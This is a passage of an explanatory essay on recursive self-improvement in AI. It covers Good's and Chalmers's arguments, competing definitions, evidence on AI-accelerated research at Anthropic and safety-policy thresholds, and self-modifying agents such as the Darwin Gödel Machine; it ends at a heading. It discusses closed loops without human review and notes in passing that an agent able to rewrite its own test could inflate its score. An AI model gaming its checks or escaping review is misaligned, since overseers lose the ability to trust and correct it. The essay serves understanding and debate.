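# Recursive self-improvement: what the term means, where its thresholds lie and at what level to describe it

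## What recursive self-improvement is, and why it is hard to say whether it is happening

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps develop better AI, which then contributes more to the next round of development. For decades the idea was discussed mostly by philosophers and forecasters, but in 2026 it became a claim about what particular companies are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, use their own models to help build their next models, and both use the term "recursive self-improvement" when they discuss this work.

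Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply the term to any feedback from AI into improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Someone who accepts every figure the companies publish may therefore still not know whether recursive self-improvement is happening.

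### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far outdoes any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument takes up two sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), filled in the steps that Good had left to the reader:

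1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at it than any human, and can design a machine better than the best that humans can design.
3. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and can do the same in its turn.
5. If each machine does what it is able to do, a series of ever better machines follows. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

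Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's AI. He also expected it by 2000, but no such machine had been built by then.

Good left several of his terms undefined, most importantly "better". He did not say better at what, or by how much. Chalmers pointed out that the argument requires that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and that the result depends on the scale. Suppose four successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130 on some test. Improvement is steady when measured in points, because each machine gains ten on its predecessor, but it is slowing when measured in percentages, because the gains are 10, 9.1 and 8.3 percent.

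Whether self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion depends on how much each machine improves on the last. Chalmers considered the most crucial assumption to be what he called the "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first is an explosion.

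Good didn't say how fast the process would be either. Chalmers separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and quoted a 1996 example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the example, the designers are programs running on the computers they improve, and computing speed doubles after every two years of work, measured in the designers' own time. The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years, the next one year and the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers said that physics rules out an infinite series of this kind. An intelligence explosion could in principle happen without a speed explosion, and vice versa.

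The word "design" also hides a difficulty, because a faster chip still has to be built after it is designed. In Good's argument, each machine designs another machine rather than improving itself. The "self" was added later. Among the wordings collected in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the phrase "recursive self-improvement" first appears in a 2007 chapter by Yudkowsky.

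Chalmers also offered a version of Good's argument that doesn't depend on intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Other abilities then increase to the extent that they correlate with it. One of his candidates was programming ability, which makes his version a better guide to the present than Good's original, since AI has taken over more work in programming than in any other field.

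### How a model comes about, and where AI does the work

I. J. Good started with a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, but in the laboratories of 2026, AI does some steps of AI research and people do others.

Most of the systems in question are large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable values. Developers train a model by feeding it data and gradually changing these values to improve its outputs. Early in training, the data are mostly text, and the model learns to predict what comes next. Later, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards successful attempts. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

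A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by finding better methods. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies compute by algorithmic progress to get *effective compute*. If a company trains its next model with three times the compute, and its new methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

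Most of the people at these companies who might one day hand their work to a machine are searching for better methods. They have ideas, write code, run experiments on small models, read the results, and put what works into a *successor model*, a new model that replaces the old one. If the successor then helps with the next search, the process becomes a cycle, called the *research loop*. AI now helps with most parts of this loop, largely through *agents*. An agent is a model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, running code, looking at the outcome and deciding what to try next.

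**Data.** Reinforcement learning needs simulated workplaces, each with a task, files and criteria for success. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a human expert designs the documents, spreadsheets and scoring. Laboratories buy such environments by the thousand. Agents can speed up production, starting with the expert interview. Models also write synthetic training data and filter out poor examples, as the sceptical *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (Pickering, 2026) acknowledges.

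Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still mostly decided what the code was for.

**Experiments.** Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The task suits a machine because the goal and the score are fixed in advance. In a less structured trial, Claude agents worked on the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between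 the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

**Evaluation.** Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets a real codebase and bug report, and must fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years, after which the benchmark could no longer measure progress. Models also help with evaluation. They write new test cases, and at Anthropic, Claude reviews each proposed code change.

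The remaining work is mostly judgement about which problem to work on, which result to trust and when to give up. Anthropic looked for signs of this judgement in various models by asking what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. The best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic chose the moments where the human had erred, as the company points out, and because another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

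ABC News reported that by September Anthropic was describing Claude as leading 26% of its model research and development. Anthropic used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The *human share*, the part of the work in the research loop that people still do, is clearly shrinking, though unevenly. A model that did all of the research would still need chips and electricity, and Anthropic lists chip production and the growth of power grids among the possible limits on progress.

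### One laboratory, three verdicts

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the closest look outsiders had yet taken at a leading company's research loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers had only an incomplete account to argue from.

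Within twelve days, three writers reached different views on whether recursive self-improvement was under way. invertedpassion wrote that a crude form of it was already happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered it still to come, and said that a naive extrapolation put "full" recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, called it a speculative concept and asked what the "self" in it was supposed to be. Earlier, *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch on Anthropic's June figures, had called the prospect "distant" and predicted that it would take a number of breakthroughs.

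Some of this disagreement is about what the term means. Pickering accepts that models generate data, write code and evaluate outputs for their successors, but denies that this is self-improvement, because people still set the objectives and check the data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described much the same practice to ABC News and said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years. The two do not seem to disagree about what the laboratories are doing.

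Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on terms, because they concern what will happen. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden runaway, whereas Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck that would prevent one. Published research does not yet settle the disagreement. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. It found no proof of reliably accelerating improvement, and Wen warned that repeated optimisation is not enough to establish recursion.

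invertedpassion also warned readers that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had a financial interest in showing an acceleration. That is a good reason to treat the company's figures with care, but it does not help determine what they would amount to if they were all correct.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts depend on how their terms are defined. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Whether that comes true will depend on what "fully" means, because the word may or may not allow for a person who chooses the goal and approves the budget.

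Whether recursive self-improvement is happening matters more because company safety policies contain *thresholds*, stated conditions that oblige someone to act once they are met. Cotra took METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", while the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier set of models, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

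Lawmakers face the same difficulty. Lorica writes that proposals to regulate the leading laboratories have to answer "what counts as AI-driven self-improvement", and Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell it apart from routine AI development. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or pause work on the most advanced models. That option is of little use without a way to tell when to use it.

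### The choices behind a verdict

Anyone who says that recursive self-improvement is or is not happening has settled the following points, often without noticing:

1. **What the "self" is.** It could be one model that changes its own workings, a line of models in which each builds the next, or a whole company of people and machines.
2. **How much human work may remain.** Thickstun allows a great deal. Clark's forecast allows almost none.
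3. **How strong the feedback must be.** In Chalmers's shrinking series every machine improves on the last and the process still peters out. One has to decide whether that counts.
4. **At what level to describe the process.** A fifty-fold gain on one task can go together with a doubling for a company and no visible change in the economy.
5. **In what unit, and over what period, to measure progress.** Test scores and effective compute can give different answers for the same models, and so can a good half-year and the five years around it.
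6. **Where to set the threshold.** Even with everything else agreed, somebody has to say how much is enough, and what has to happen then.

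## Sorting the definitions in use

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has collected definitions from 28 publications dated between 1965 and 2026. The catalogue covers the range of ideas related to recursive self-improvement, and only five of the 28 publications use that phrase as their term. Most of the others introduced a term that nobody else adopted.

Several related terms refer to a result, regardless of what produces it. The economist William Nordhaus placed the "singularity" at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year, and the researcher Tom Davidson's "explosive growth" starts at 30%. An economy could reach 30% because robots build factories, even if no robot designs a better robot. The definitions below all describe the process of self-improvement, and they differ in what that process must involve.

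Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a research note for METR, sorted these definitions into three groups. They write that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. The first group counts any such feedback. The second requires feedback strong enough to cause *super-exponential growth*, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, for example from 10 to 12 to 15 percent a year. Growth at a constant 10 percent a year would be exponential. The third group requires AI to do the work without people.

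Whitfill and Cunningham count the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who accept any feedback. They put Lambert in the group that requires strong feedback, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in the group that requires autonomy. The grouping is useful but slightly too simple, because strength and autonomy are separate properties and a definition can require both.

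### Any feedback at all

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the widest definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses the term "very inclusively", for cases where people still do almost all of the work as well as cases where AI does all of it. The AI may improve its own files or build an entirely new system, and the term applies whether progress explodes, speeds up by some multiple, or fizzles out.

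Ord had a good reason to define the term this broadly. His paper is about which conditions produce which kind of growth, and a definition that already included the growth would have settled the question in advance. But we then learn very little about the present from the term. One of his examples is a 2016 project in which researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, so by his definition some recursive self-improvement has been going on for ten years. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI wrote in 2026 of "early signs" of it in today's systems. Those signs are not early if any feedback counts, so OpenAI presumably meant something narrower, but it didn't specify what in that sentence.

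In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term much as Ord does. They write that recursive improvement could take many forms, including AI that creates or selects better training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly happening already. They expect the largest effects if AI research becomes fully automatic, and say the loop could in principle lead to super-exponential growth. They use the same term whether or not the process is strong or autonomous.

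### Feedback that keeps its strength

Lambert's three conditions are much harder to meet. He requires a closed loop, in which models keep improving and produce further models. Each new model must also bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and the process must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Whitfill and Cunningham list him under strength, but his demand for a closed loop is at least partly about autonomy. Lambert thinks friction breaks these conditions in practice, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. So he can agree that AI tools are transforming research jobs and still deny that recursive self-improvement is happening.

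The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar line before large language models existed. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes a program without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code in this way, to escape detection.
- **Weak self-improvement** makes a program better at its task but is unlikely to change its basic method. Yampolskiy's examples are evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. The gains soon shrink.
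- **Strong self-improvement**, the only level he calls recursive, requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and can replace its basic method several times over. In 2015 he knew of no software that did this.

Yampolskiy excludes improvement that comes from simply adding hardware. A system that buys more memory of the same type runs better but is no better at improving itself, whereas a system that invents a faster type of memory might qualify.

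He also describes a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, leaving it about 24% faster than it began. The program has used an improved version of itself to improve itself again, which is recursion in the ordinary sense of the word, but it falls short of Yampolskiy's strong level.

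The example also points to a practical problem with any definition based on the strength of the feedback. The program looks very successful after one pass, and only the second pass shows that the gains are shrinking. At an AI company, a pass is roughly a generation of models. Judging whether the feedback is strong enough therefore requires comparable figures from several generations, and the companies have been using AI heavily for only a few.

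Economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to estimate from existing data whether the feedback was strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration* in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The term means progress that keeps speeding up through feedback alone, without faster growth in outside inputs. Their back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the feedback is not strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine authors, call the estimates very loose. They also explain that the group decided against using "RSI" as a technical term because the competing definitions had caused so much confusion.

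### No people in the loop

Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". In the same month, Clark wrote in his newsletter that he had gathered evidence that recursive self-improvement had started at Anthropic.

In *Import AI 460* (2026), Clark uses two definitions of recursive self-improvement: a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. His evidence is for the prosaic version, and he calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

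"Compounding", though, requires each speed-up to help bring about the next. A laboratory that becomes four times as productive and stays there has sped up without compounding. Clark's main evidence was an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic merged, which shows that a lot more code is being written but not that one increase caused the next.

A month earlier, Axios had used "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to speeding up AI research, in a report on the research agenda of Anthropic's in-house institute. Someone who followed the news about Anthropic in May and June could have seen the term used in the wide sense, the strict sense and a sense in between.

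Even the strict meaning shifts with the wording. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Clark forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Axios reported this as a model fully *training* its successor, and the maximalist version is about *designing* one. If people designed the successor and a model carried out the whole training run by itself, that would fit the Axios wording but not the maximalist one. Clark's forecast would come true if a model was able to build its successor, even if its owners never let it try. Clark also expects a proof of concept with a smaller, cheaper model within a year or two, before anything comparable at the frontier, and reporters will probably not distinguish between the two in their headlines.

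*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds. In "easy RSI", AI systems fully replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In "hard RSI", an AI rebuilds its own structure while keeping its memories and goals. The endpoint Favaro and Clark describe is closer to easy RSI.

### Systems that keep their own changes

People who build self-improving software often use a definition that fits none of the three groups. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such software, defines recursive self-improvement as an agent modifying itself, keeping the changes, and using the changed version both for later tasks and to make further changes.

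They describe the system at round *t* as a pair, A(*t*) = (M(*t*), H(*t*)). M is the language model and H is the *harness*, everything around the model that turns it into an agent: its tools, instructions, memory, skills and code. In each round, an updater, which may be the agent itself or a separate program, proposes a change. A test or a judge provides feedback on the change, and a rule then determines whether it stays. The result is A(*t* + 1).

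This definition does not require the gains to be large or to grow, or the model M to change. One system in the survey organises records of its past interactions into notes and revises the links between them. The survey includes it because its memory changes and it uses the new memory later, even though it does no AI research. But the system must change *itself*, so the definition excludes an AI that builds a separate, better AI, unless one counts the two as a single system.

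### What 1,250 papers are about

Most of the research literature studies modest versions of the idea. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behaviour while in use, for example by criticising and revising a draft. In 340, it improves through training on data or rewards that it generates itself. Another 318 are about improving the evaluator, meaning the judge or test that determines what counts as better. Only 139 are about AI that does AI research, and the remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

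Chen, Wang and Qu then sorted the papers by who or what checks the improvement. In the first kind, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, checks the changes while people audit the results and control deployment. In the third, called a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the second kind, and closed loops are rare in every category.

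The survey draws yet another distinction, between *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and *open-ended* recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the method of improvement, with nothing external keeping it fixed. By this test, even a model that built its successor without help might count as bounded if people had fixed the benchmark the successor had to beat.

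The survey also found that self-improvement works about as well as the method used to check the results. Formal proof checkers give the best results, and a model's own opinion of its work gives the worst. The survey cites research showing that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for faithfulness to the original. Researchers responded by adding outside checks, such as running the code or looking up the facts. Chen, Wang and Qu call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". In this line of work, improvement has been better with less autonomy, which is a good reason to treat strength and autonomy as separate standards.

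The counts are approximate. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, one person corrected the mistakes, and about one in seven of the 379 papers in a supplementary batch was largely off topic. The survey can also cover only what laboratories publish, which is a more serious limitation because the most advanced loops are inside companies that publish selectively.

### Six cases

The table applies four of these definitions to six cases. "Any AI contribution" is Ord's definition, and "keeps its own changes" is Zhou and colleagues'. "Rising growth rate" is the super-exponential growth that Whitfill and Cunningham's second group requires. "Autonomous successor" is Favaro and Clark's.

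| Case | Any AI contribution | Keeps its own changes | Rising growth rate | Autonomous successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | Probably | No | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training | Yes | Only if Gemini's training is part of the system | No | No |
| A model trains on its own outputs | Yes | Yes, if the new version writes the next data | Not shown | No |
| An agent rewrites its own code | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No |
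| Coding agents write most of a laboratory's code | Yes | Only if the laboratory is the system | Not yet, on current estimates | No |
| Human engineers use faster computers to design faster computers | No | No | No | No |

In neural architecture search, a program generates many designs for a neural network, trains and tests them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Clark mentions it as an early way to automate experiments. Ord's definition probably covers it, since it resembles his 2016 example. But the winning network, which may be excellent at recognising images, isn't used to design other networks. Yampolskiy uses Yudkowsky's term for this, "non-recursive optimization", in which one part of a system improves another part but stays the same itself. Counting it as recursive self-improvement in effect drops the requirement that the improvement be recursive.

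AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does speed up the training of the Gemini models it relies on, though only slightly. These models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for new proposals. Novikov and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in a neural network. This made the multiplication code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the code takes up only about a twentieth of the training time.

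Gemini has therefore helped to produce the next Gemini, which can power the next AlphaEvolve, and this is enough to meet Ord's definition. Super-exponential growth would require the saved day to help produce a larger saving next time, and nothing in the figures suggests that it does. Whether AlphaEvolve has changed *itself* depends on whether one counts Gemini's training as part of AlphaEvolve, since the program it improved belongs to that training.

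A model that trains on its own outputs can meet Zhou and colleagues' definition more directly. SEAL, one of the systems in their survey, writes its own training material, trains on it, and receives a reward if its performance rises, so it also learns to write better material. More commonly, laboratories train a newer model on synthetic data from an older one. Genewein and colleagues have this case in mind, and here the system keeps its own changes only if the newer model takes over writing the data. It is doubtful whether the gains can grow. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that the quality of the model's output limits how far such training can go, and that a typical failure is model collapse, in which models trained on model output gradually get worse.

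Most people would probably picture recursive self-improvement as an agent that rewrites its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits the program that runs it and keeps versions that pass an evaluation, each of which can make the next edit. Its language model doesn't change, however, so the process produces a better agent but no successor model. This is the clearest case in the table for anyone who looks for a machine that changes itself. Favaro and Clark can reasonably exclude it, because they look for a machine that develops the next machine.

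Of the six cases, the coding agents have the largest practical effect and are the most debated. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Human code review has become a bottleneck. This is far more than Ord's definition requires. It falls short of Favaro and Clark's definition because people still choose most of the goals. Zhou and colleagues' definition fits only if the "self" is the whole laboratory, since no individual agent rewrites itself.

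The table includes human engineers as a control. Their work forms a recursive loop, since better computers help people design still better computers. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for sixty years. That is a doubling roughly every 21 months at a fairly steady rate, so the growth has been exponential but not super-exponential. Even Ord's definition excludes this loop, because it involves no AI. Yampolskiy would call human scientists with ever better software tools a limited form of "indirect" recursive improvement, but he doubts that one can speak of *self*-improvement while the scientists themselves stay the same. Ord's definition would include the engineers' loop once their design software contained a trained model, as some chip design software now does, even if the work went no faster.

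None of the six cases clearly meets the standard in either of the two strictest columns, but two imaginary laboratories show how those standards differ. In the first, AI does all the work, but the gains from successive models shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, as in Chalmers's series. This laboratory has recursive self-improvement by Favaro and Clark's definition. In the second, the yearly growth rate rises from 10% to 12% to 15%, but people choose every research question and approve every model, so no model builds its successor alone.

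The second laboratory is close to what Anthropic expects. Favaro and Clark describe three futures and think the evidence points to the one in which AI development becomes substantially automated and efficiency gains compound, while people still set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This would not be recursive self-improvement by their definition, however fast AI development went.

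## Deciding what the "self" is

AlphaEvolve keeps its own changes only if Gemini's training counts as part of it, and Anthropic's coding agents keep theirs only if the whole laboratory counts as one system. Both conclusions depend on where one draws the boundary of the system that improves, and there are at least six places to draw it.

| The "self" | What gets better | What makes it better |
|---|---|---|
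| A running program | Its own code | The same code |
| A model's weights | The adjustable values in the network | A training program, using data that the model may have written |
| An agent | The tools, instructions, memory and code around a model | The agent, while the model stays the same |
| A line of models | The next model | The current model and human researchers |
| A laboratory | Its models, methods and software | Its staff and models together |
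| The economy | All of these, plus chips, power stations and schools | Everyone and everything in it |

If the "self" is defined narrowly, it often excludes whatever does the improving. For example, a separate program following rules that people wrote adjusts a language model's *weights* (the values that training sets), even if the model supplied the data. A broad definition includes nearly everything that could help, so nearly every improvement counts as self-improvement. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, which sorts the possibilities by what changes, even includes acquiring resources other than AI, so a company that borrows money to rent more computers would count as improving itself.

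Which parts of a system matter most is also debatable. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rank current systems by the layer each one changes, in the order prompts, memory, weights and the code around the model. They treat that code as the most fundamental layer. But most of a language model's thinking happens in the weights, and an agent can rewrite all the surrounding code without changing them.

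### A mind that rewrites its own algorithm

The narrowest meaning comes from Yudkowsky. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, an early notice about one of his papers, described a "seed AI" as one that can "understand and rewrite its own source code". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave "recursive self-enhancement" as one reason AI might pass the human level quickly. He listed it separately from self-improvement and from adding hardware, so he evidently meant something more specific than either.

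His 2007 chapter on seed AI explains the difference by dividing any improvement process into an improver and the material it works on. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the material builds on itself but the improver stays the same. Human knowledge grows this way. Each discovery makes others easier, but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed in thousands of years. In a *strongly* self-improving process, the gains also make the improver better.

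In 2008 Yudkowsky held a long written debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one AI could suddenly race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI assigned to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is ordinary programming, except that the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, so it can install the new one in itself and start the next job with a better memory. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the invention of farming, which fed more inventors but did not change how their brains worked.

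### The Gödel machine

The most exact design for such a system is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described it as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, provided it first proves that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Both belong to the code it can change.
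2. It also has a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and its *utility*, the quantity it has to maximise. Typically, the utility at time *t* is the total reward *r* it can expect until its life ends at time *T*: *u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].
3. The proof searcher produces pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program.
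4. It continues until it proves that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
5. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything in its software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point per step. Rewriting its code would take 100 steps, during which it would earn nothing, but it would then earn 1.2 points per step. Its total would be 900 × 1.2 = 1,080 points instead of 1,000, so the rewrite is worthwhile. With only 500 steps left, the total would be 400 × 1.2 = 480 points instead of 500, so the machine should keep its current code.

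If the machine leaves its code alone, it may also find something better later. If another 50 steps of searching would turn up an equally slow rewrite that earns 1.5 points per step, waiting is worth 50 + 850 × 1.5 = 1,325 points. The machine then cannot prove that the rewrite it already has is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms, its resources and the way it began its search.

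The proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some real improvements. With limited time it will pass over many more. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because people improve AI all the time by trying things out, without proving anything.

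### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, an extra testing tool may confuse a coding agent, depending on the model and the task.

The system starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code to produce a new agent. The new agent takes a coding test of ten tasks, and gets more tasks if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Mediocre agents can stay because their descendants may turn out better.

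After 80 rounds, the SWE-bench score had risen from 20% to 50%, and the score on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a kind of peer review for their work.

These gains alone do not show that *self*-improvement mattered, because any capable programmer might have added the same features. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, so the editor never got better. This version did worse than the full system, as did one that had no archive and always built on the newest agent. The comparison with the unchanging editor is the paper's most important result, because it suggests that better agents were also better at making agents.

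The language model, the benchmark, and the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues write that such agents could in principle rewrite the training of their own model, but they left this for later because of the cost.

In the Polyglot experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the editing and OpenAI's o3-mini took the test, so the "self" that improved can only be the code around the two models. A higher score shows that the new code helps o3-mini solve problems, but we have to assume that it also helps Claude edit code. Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption that skill on the benchmark carries over to self-modification.

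Later systems have moved some of these boundaries. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools during a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

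A system probably could not usefully include everything in the "self" it modifies. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues mathematically that modification always needs something outside the operation, and that the usual picture of self-reference collapses once a system modifies that too. Keeping the test outside the self also has a practical benefit, because an agent that could rewrite its own test could get full marks by making it easier.

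### Lermen's objection to the wider use

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues for keeping Yudkowsky's narrow meaning. OpenAI has said that its goal is recursive self-improvement, with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers along the way. Lermen thinks this describes AI that automates AI research rather than recursive self-improvement, because current systems have no special insight into their own workings.

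Suppose a model's working memory is too small for research. In the narrow sense of recursive self-improvement, the model would find the part responsible and enlarge it. A language model might well detect the same problem, but it would not be able to identify what to change in its billions of weights. Lermen expects it to work much as human researchers do, by collecting better data, adjusting settings, improving the training tasks and checking whether the scores go up.

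This is a fair description of the research loop, but it combines two separate conditions, that the system works on itself and that it understands what it is working on. A program could meet only the first by making random changes to its own weights and keeping the good ones. A model with excellent tools for reading the inside of another model would meet only the second. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are in between, since they can read all of their own code but none of their model's weights.

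Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think understanding is the important condition. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equal or better ones. His self-reproducing machine contained a description of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang hypothesize that lasting self-improvement likewise requires a system to recover and use an adequate description of whatever it is improving. They find no evidence that today's language models can do this completely.

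What counts as an adequate description of the "self" depends on what the "self" includes. If it is a bare language model, the description has to cover the model's weights, but if it is an agent's surrounding code, the agent can read it directly. If it is a line of successor models, it is not clear that anyone needs such a description. Human researchers have built every generation of language models so far without understanding in detail how the previous one worked, so a model that replaced those researchers could presumably do so too.

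### Does the narrow kind go faster?

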